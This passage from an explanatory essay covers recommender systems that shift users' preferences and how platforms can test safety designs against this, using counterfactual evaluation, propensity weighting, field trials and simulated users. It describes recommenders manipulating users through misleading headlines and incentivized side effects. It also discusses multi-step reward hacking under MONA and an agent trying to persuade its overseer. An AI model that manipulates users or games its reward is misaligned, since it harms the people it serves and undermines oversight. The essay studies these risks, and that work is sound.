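Suppose a site shows each user five links, whether or not the user clicks. An honest headline has a 50% chance of a click. A misleading one has a 60% chance the first time, but after seeing it the user clicks on any later link only 30% of the time. Five misleading headlines get 0.6 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.8 expected clicks, compared with 2.5 for five honest ones. A recommender that is rewarded for actual clicks and plans for all five links would show honest headlines until the last link, when there are no later clicks to lose. The redesigned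 recommender would show five misleading headlines, because it scores each one as if the user had not yet seen a misleading headline and so predicts 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 clicks. This is worse for both the user and the company.

Designers could prevent this by letting the click model follow changes in trust while holding other opinions fixed, much as Farquhar and colleagues treated loyalty in their simulation. But a user's trust in a news site may depend on their politics, so trust could become a proxy for political opinion, as mace skills did for rankings.

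### The assumption of stability

The design still has side effects, so it is safe only if users' opinions are stable or unlikely to be harmed by those effects. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box. Someone who knows where to press can open the box easily, but fumbling with it or even using it as a mallet will not make it come apart.

They also draw a comparison with computer security. A program that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their files protects them from accidents but not from attackers, who can type the same words. A secret password would protect against both. Path-specific objectives suit situations like that of the typed confirmation, where accidents are unlikely and deliberate action is the danger.

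A recommender selects posts for their appeal, so its side effects are not random. Suppose a site has 100 political posts, of which 10 are radicalizing. Random recommendations would show a radicalizing post 10% of the time. If users with their original opinions would find those 10 posts no more appealing than the others, the redesigned recommender will show them about that often. But if they are the 10 most appealing posts, it will show all of them before anything else. Users whose opinions are fairly stable under random recommendations may change their opinions when they see these posts first.

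Farquhar and colleagues recognize this danger. In their example, the content that most interests a user would also radicalize them. They suggest calling the result an "incentivized side-effect" and trace it to mutual information between the delicate state and the reward, which also undermined the design in the mace version of the game. They leave the study of such side effects to future work.

Training can also leave a system with habits that its current reward does not encourage. In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues state that their method removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking but does not guarantee that the agent won't do it. If developers have given a language model a "character", the model may pursue hacks that later training does not directly reward. A recommender built on such a model might try to persuade its users even though the redesigned reward gives it no reason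 to. The MONA agent also still has an incentive to convince its overseer that an action will turn out well.

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how much preferences may shift. A limit like this would apply to side effects as well as to deliberate influence. To enforce it, a platform would have to estimate how much its recommendations had changed users' preferences, and the redesigned reward was supposed to make that estimate unnecessary.

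One harmful outcome under ordinary behaviour is enough to show that a state is unstable, but stability is a matter of degree that designers can judge only from evidence. Farquhar and colleagues hope that competing influences keep political beliefs stable. Campaigns and newspapers push people in different directions, but a recommender that keeps choosing whatever appealed to a user's original opinions may push in the same direction every day. Evidence from one collection of posts may also be a poor guide to the next, because the most appealing posts in a new collection could be the ones that change people most.

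## Testing a safety design when the unexposed user is never observed

Suppose a platform has built a recommender that is meant not to change users' preferences. To check that it works, the platform would need to know what each user prefers after some months with the new design, and what the same user would have preferred after the same months under a baseline policy, such as random recommendations. It can observe only one of these outcomes for each user. Estimating the other is called counterfactual evaluation.

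Write xₜ(D) for a user's preference at time t under the new design and xₜ(B) for the same user's preference under the baseline policy. The induced shift is

xₜ(D) − xₜ(B).

In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) draw a causal graph in which each user's initial preference is an unobserved cause of their ratings. They distinguish interventional questions, about what would happen if someone changed part of the system, from counterfactual questions, about what would have happened to a user given everything that user actually did. They describe the quantities behind counterfactual measures as "hard (if not impossible) to obtain in practice".

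An interventional answer is often enough for a safety test. If a platform randomly assigns users to D or B, the difference between the two groups' average preferences estimates the average induced shift. But as with the population surveys discussed earlier, the average shift could be zero even if individual users' preferences changed a lot.

### How a wrong baseline reverses the result

Designers may instead want to compare users with their original preferences, x₀, but an error in estimating x₀ can make the worse design look better. Take the L users, whose original chance of clicking on a topic was 0.30 but whose pooled click rate was 0.35. Suppose design X leaves these users at 0.36 and design Y at 0.27. Y keeps them closer to their original preference, but X appears to do so if the pooled rate is used as x₀.

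| Design | Preference afterwards | Distance from the true 0.30 | Distance from the pooled 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Y | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Y moved people half as far as X did, but a platform that relied on the pooled estimate would choose X. A much smaller error would also have led it to choose X, because any estimate of x₀ above 0.315, the midpoint between 0.27 and 0.36, makes X look safer.

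Testing more users would not reveal the mistake, since it would only measure 0.36 and 0.27 more precisely. The platform would also miss the mistake if it had trained X with a penalty for moving users away from the same estimate. The training would have pushed users toward 0.35, and the platform would conclude from the test that the training had worked.

A randomized trial of X against Y would correctly measure a gap of 0.09, regardless of what anyone assumed about x₀. But the gap alone doesn't show which design moved users further from where they started.

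### Reweighting a log of clicks

Trials are slow and expensive, so platforms often try to evaluate a new design from clicks they have already logged. The log over-represents items the old recommender tended to show. Inverse propensity scoring corrects for this by giving more weight to reactions that were unlikely to enter the log.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, compare showing someone an item to giving a patient a drug. For U users and I items, their estimate is

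(1/UI) × Σ δ(u, i)/P(u, i),

where the sum runs over the reactions in the log. P(u, i) is the propensity, meaning the probability that the log would contain user u's reaction to item i. The term δ(u, i) is whatever the analyst wants to average, such as the error in a predicted rating. A reaction that had a 1 in 20 chance of entering the log counts 20 times.

Schnabel and colleagues tested weighted error estimates on a table of film ratings in which they knew every entry. They revealed about 5% of the table, chosen so that some ratings were much more likely to appear than others, as in real data. One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to some films that users would have given one star. Another wrongly gave five stars equally often to films that users would have given four. The true average errors were 0.102 for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Without weights, the revealed ratings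 gave estimates of 0.011 and 0.173, which ranked the worse predictions first, because people seldom rate films they dislike. The weighted estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

The method is right on average if every propensity is above zero and the analyst knows them all. It also assumes that each rating is a fixed number, either recorded in the log or missing. That assumption is reasonable for a single choice but fails when earlier recommendations have changed the preference behind the rating.

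Suppose an old recommender showed L users a post on the topic with probability 0.2 at every step and something unrelated otherwise. Each post on the topic raises the chance of a click by 0.1. A new design would show the topic at every step. An analyst estimates the new design's click rate at a given step by weighting each user who saw the topic at that step by 1/0.2 = 5.

| Step | True click rate under the new design | Estimate that weights only the current choice | Users whose whole history matches the new design |
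|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 in 5 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1 in 25 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 1 in 3,125 |

The estimate is exact at the first step. By the fifth, it misses four-fifths of the change in preference, because the users who saw the topic at that step had seen an average of 0.8 earlier posts about it, rather than the four they would have seen under the new design.

To get 0.70, the analyst has to weight whole sequences. If π is the new design, π₀ the old one, uₖ the recommendation at step k and hₖ the user's history up to then, the weight at step t is

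w = π(u₁ | h₁)/π₀(u₁ | h₁) × … × π(uₜ | hₜ)/π₀(uₜ | hₜ).

At the fifth step, this gives a weight of 5⁵ = 3,125 to the few users who saw the topic five times in a row and zero to everyone else. After ten steps, only about one user in ten million would have a nonzero weight. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, show that the variance of such weights can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023) adds that the weights degenerate when the new policy differs greatly from the old one. A safety design is likely to differ greatly, since it is meant to avoid some of what the old recommender did.

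Analysts often cap the weights so that a few users don't dominate the estimate. In the example, a cap of 100 would lower the estimate at the fifth step from 0.70 to about 0.02 if the analyst still divided by the total number of users. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) attributes a discrepancy in its step-wise estimate to capped weights and imperfect knowledge of the old system's probabilities. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions* (2020) reports that existing estimators were either biased or extremely variable in simulations where a user's reaction to one item depended on reactions to earlier ones, as it might in a music playlist.

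Liu and colleagues avoid the long product by weighting states instead of sequences. Suppose states are arranged in a ring, and one policy mostly steps clockwise while another mostly steps anticlockwise. Their sequences look very different, but in the long run both policies visit every state equally often, so the analyst needs to weight only the current step. A recommender's state, however, includes the user's current preference, which the log doesn't contain. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) states that efficient estimates of this kind require analysts to observe all the states that mediate long-term effects. Analysts could use each user's complete history in place of the preference, but hardly any two users share a complete history, so matches would again be rare.

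Even a good estimate of clicks may reveal little about preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses a live video recommender whose engineers corrected for the old system's choices. The correction nearly tripled the nominations of videos from outside the usual top ranks, and a further correction raised watch time by 0.85%. The engineers had justified the work by arguing that recommendations change users over time, but they never separated that effect from the effect of showing people different videos.

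### Simulated shoppers and simulated retweets

In a simulator, researchers can run the same artificial user under both policies and record its preferences, so they can observe the unexposed user, but the result depends on the rules they gave that user.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, built a simulated shop from five years of purchases by 2,191 Amazon customers. Each simulated customer either takes a product from the recommender's list or chooses independently from a mixture of popular products, past purchases and unfamiliar ones. The recommender periodically retrains on these purchases. Over time, individual customers bought a wider range of products, while purchases across the shop became more concentrated on a few.

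Customers can buy a wider range of products without their tastes changing. In this simulated shop, a product's appeal depends on its popularity, the customer's past purchases and chance, and the customer has no original preference that the recommender could alter. A simulator for testing a safety design needs both an original preference, x₀, and an explicit rule for how exposure changes it. Nobody knows which rule real people follow, so designers should try several, simulating users who grow fond of what they see, users who get bored and users who drift back. A design that manipulates any of these groups deserves suspicion, but passing covers only the kinds of users the programmers thought of.

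Fitting the rules to real behaviour seems to offer a way out. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, did this with Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022. Their Exposure-Engagement model predicts how often a user will retweet a politician or news outlet in the next month by multiplying three quantities:

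posts the user views × share of those views that go to the account × chance of retweeting one of its posts.

Two parameters set the number of views. Three more set how the platform divides those views among accounts, based on how often each account posts and what similar users retweeted. The sixth sets how strongly the chance of a retweet depends on the user's past behaviour. The fitted model described the next month better than a repetition of the previous month's retweets in 54 of 55 months. The exception was March 2020, when the pandemic reached Italy.

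The researchers then changed the exposure parameters to imitate a chronological feed. In every simulation at full coverage, users spread their retweets over more accounts and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more. The average user made 1.5 fewer retweets a month. The model can estimate the change in audience overlap, which ordinary experiments on individuals would not detect.

The model can't measure an induced shift in preferences. The Twitter data contain no record of what anyone saw, so whether the model estimates that someone who retweeted five posts had seen 20 or 100 depends only on the assumed form of its equations. The model also bases the chance of a retweet on the previous month's rate. If a user retweeted 4 of an account's 16 posts, it raises 4/16 to a fitted power and uses the result for the next month. Twitter's recommender had already been running for years, so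 that rate reflects a preference it had influenced.

When Pisani and colleagues switch the feed, they keep this response rule unchanged, so they assume that the new feed has no effect on users' tastes within the month. The model also gives users no chance of retweeting an account they did not retweet the month before, so the simulated feed cannot create a new interest. The researchers acknowledge that the model captures an immediate response and leaves out longer adaptation, such as changes in whom people follow. It could help a platform screen designs by the content they would show, before running a trial to measure their effects on users.

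### Field experiments with attitude surveys

A randomized trial needs no rule for how preferences change. Three recent trials included surveys of attitudes. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with a TikTok-like platform in India with about 200 million users. For a random 1% of users, the platform replaced the list of numbers that summarizes each user's tastes (the embedding) with random numbers. Gauthier and colleagues ran the X experiment described earlier. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to rearrange what volunteers saw on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election.

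| Trial | People and duration | Comparison | Attitudes surveyed beforehand? | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra | About 2 million treated users and 6 million controls, February to December 2023 | Random embeddings or the usual feed | No | None detected among more than 8,000 people surveyed |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 people, seven weeks in 2023 | Algorithmic or chronological feed | Partisanship yes, policy views no | Policy views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative after switching the algorithm on, no effect after switching it off |
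| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 people, up to six months in 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings or the platforms' own | Yes | Hostility between parties down 0.03 standard deviations |

Kalra's trial comes closest to a comparison with random recommendations. Over the first month, treated users saw 27% fewer toxic posts (Kalra focuses on those attacking India's Muslim minority), shared 20% fewer, and spent 35% less time on the platform. But they were 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. Kalra concludes that online behaviour mostly reflects fixed tastes, which people keep acting on when the algorithm recommends less of what they like.

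The experiment's results would fit equally well if the old feed had created some of those tastes, which then persisted after the feed changed. Kalra's formal model cannot distinguish these explanations, because it assumes that each user's fixed taste for toxic posts equals the share of toxic posts in the user's feed before the experiment. For someone like Boris, whose preferences the recommender had already changed, the model would treat the influenced preference as the original one.

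Kalra's survey rules out differences of about five percentage points, but it could also have missed real effects slightly smaller than that. On X, switching the algorithm on changed the share of people with a given policy view by roughly five points, for example by 4.7 points for Republican policy priorities and 5.5 points for the belief that investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable.

The platform drew the new random embeddings from a region around the average user's embedding, so treated users received something close to an average feed, still shaped by the platform's ranking. The trial therefore measures the effect of personalization, and a uniformly random choice of posts could have given a different result.

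The results of the X trial depended on which feed participants were using when they joined. Because 24% were using the chronological feed and 76% the algorithmic one, Gauthier and colleagues ran two experiments at once. They attributed part of the difference between the two results to the algorithm leading users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after those users switched to the chronological feed.

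A platform that tested a safety design only on its existing users could easily repeat the switch-off experiment, find no change in attitudes and conclude that neither recommender had much influence. The asymmetry may have another cause, since participants had chosen their original feeds and the two groups differed in age and education. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways.

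Stray and colleagues surveyed everyone at sign-up and again just before the election and the inauguration, so they could compare the change in each person's answers between groups. Four of the five rankings were meant to reduce hostility between parties, for instance by promoting posts that both Democrats and Republicans would value. The researchers measured the small improvement against the platforms' own rankings. The first survey recorded the attitudes of people who were already using the platforms, so this trial, like the other two, did not observe x₀ and cannot show how far those rankings had already changed people.

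All three studies also lost participants. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to the first survey and 3,739 to the last, though they found no significant differences between those who dropped out and those who stayed. In the X trial, 22.7% of the people who had to switch feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of the others. Kalra checked the results with Lee bounds, as did Gauthier and colleagues. This method removes the surplus respondents from the group that kept more of them, first by dropping the highest answers and then by dropping the lowest, and estimates the effect each time. If the two estimates are close, the dropouts had little effect on the result. In the X trial, the surplus is about 2% of the people who kept their feed.

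### Stated preferences in a news app

Asking people what they like seems more direct than inferring their preferences from clicks. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) audited a news app that asks new users to choose their interests and logs recommendations and clicks. The audit covers 1,583 profiles and 17,512 clicks from January to June 2026.

Among the 698 users with enough data, 77% clicked most on a category they had stated as an interest, but shuffling the stated interests among users still gave 62%. Park also compared each user's stated interests with the three categories the user clicked on most, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of categories on both lists by the number on either. For example, the index is 1/5 for someone who chose politics, sport and technology but mostly read politics, business and world news. The average was 0.23.

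Recommendations did not explain most of the clicks either. Of the 11,440 clicks on days with a logged list of recommendations, 11.3% were on an article in that day's list, compared with the 9.1% expected by chance. Nearly two-thirds of all clicks came through headline sections. An evaluation that used only the recommendation list would have missed most of the ways people reached the news.

We can't infer how far the app changed anyone from the gap between their stated interests and their clicks. People may click on things they never thought to list, or an important event may draw them to an unfamiliar category. The log also doesn't show whether a recommendation came before or after a click on the same day.

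The app almost had a record of x₀. Every user filled in a profile on joining, before the app had recommended anything. But users could edit their profiles later, and the app stored only the current version. It could easily have kept a dated copy of each user's first profile.

### Spillovers, time and artificial respondents

A trial on a small share of users estimates how a feed affects them while everyone else's feed stays the same. Kalra's treated users made up 1% of the platform, so creators had no reason to change what they posted. Users of that platform also seldom follow one another, which kept the effects on the control group small. Both features help isolate the feed's effect on treated users, but they make the estimate less informative about a platform that adopts the new feed for everyone. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would reduce hostility more if platforms adopted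 them, partly because creators would adapt.

The groups can also affect each other through the recommender. If both designs learn from pooled clicks, each group's clicks change what the other group sees. Separate models would prevent this, but each would have less data to learn from. People also look at other things during a trial. In Kalra's study, the heaviest viewers of toxic content reported spending more time on other apps after their feed changed, so the survey may have measured the effects of both those apps and the random feed.

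Many trials are too short to show where preferences settle. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* cites advertising experiments in which users' behaviour took several months to converge. If a recommender changed people at a steady rate for a year, a seven-week trial would detect about a seventh of that year's change.

Language models that stand in for users could simulate a year of recommendations in an afternoon. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested such stand-ins against the people they represented. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both the person and the model in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and the model's was about 0.20. The model's accuracy was 0.748 with the full set of answers and 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts,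 a difference that could easily be chance.

The stand-ins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, about three times the effect of X's algorithm and more than ten times the effect that Stray and colleagues found. Some of that error would cancel out when comparing two simulated feeds if the model were wrong by the same amount under both. That assumption needs checking, because Peng and colleagues cite evidence that language models exaggerate the effects of experiments. Stand-ins may help designers find obvious failures, but they cannot yet replace observations of unexposed users.

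### A procedure for testing a design

A platform could avoid several of these problems by testing new designs on newcomers. Before making any recommendations, it would show each newcomer the same short set of test posts, in random order and in a fixed position on the page, and permanently store their dated reactions. One person's reactions would be a noisy measure of their original preferences, x₀, but the average for a group could be accurate. Asking for a reaction can help create a preference, so a random share of newcomers should skip this step. If they later behave like the others, the test posts probably had little effect.

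The early answers also reduce the number of people the trial needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.03 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 17,400 people in each of two groups. If people's early answers have a correlation of 0.8 with their later ones, adjusting for the early answers reduces that to about 6,300 in each group.

The platform would then assign newcomers at random to the new designs, the current recommender or a feed of random posts. In every group, it would reserve an occasional position for a randomly chosen test post, record the probability of each choice and keep the reactions out of the training data. Kalra notes that the Indian platform already mixes some random posts into its feeds to learn about users. Reactions to the test posts can be compared directly between groups, whereas ordinary clicks differ partly because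 each design shows different things. Because each group has used its own design, the analyst has to correct only for the random choice of a single post. Inverse propensity scoring is enough for that, without whole-sequence weights.

Researchers should report results against several baselines. Suppose designs X and Y again leave users at 0.36 and 0.27, a third group shown random posts ends at 0.33, and a fourth group using the current recommender ends at 0.40.

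| Baseline | Level | X's distance | Y's distance | Closer design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any recommendation | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.03 | Y |
| Random posts | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.06 | X |
| Current recommender | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.13 | X |

The reversal here occurs because, as in Dana's case, only the comparison with the starting level includes outside events, such as a sports tournament that made the topic more popular. It has nothing to do with measurement error. Designers should state before the trial which baseline they will use to judge the design and why, or they could pick the one that favours it.

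When people have dropped out, the report should give a range. Suppose 80% of each group completes the final test, with averages of 0.36 for X and 0.27 for Y. If the missing people could have any preference between 0 and 1, the true average lies between 0.29 and 0.49 for X and between 0.22 and 0.42 for Y, so the trial doesn't show which design stayed closer to 0.30. If the missing people differ from the rest of their group by at most 0.05 on average, X's distance from 0.30 is between 0.05 and 0.07 and Y's is between 0.02 and 0.04, so Y stayed closer. The same conclusion holds for any limit below 0.075. Publishing this threshold lets readers judge whether the dropouts could have been that different.

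People who joined years ago have no record from before their first recommendation. The platform can still compare the groups with one another for these users, but it should leave the first row of the table blank. If outside evidence limits how much past recommendations could have changed their preferences, it should enter a range instead. It could also give every group the same feed after the trial and repeat the test some months later to see whether the differences last.

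The random feed is the part of the design that is hardest to justify to the users who receive it. In Kalra's trial, it showed users who had previously seen the least toxic content about 13 toxic posts in a month instead of 10. A platform could filter out toxic posts first, but its baseline would then be a filtered feed, and it should call it that when reporting the result.
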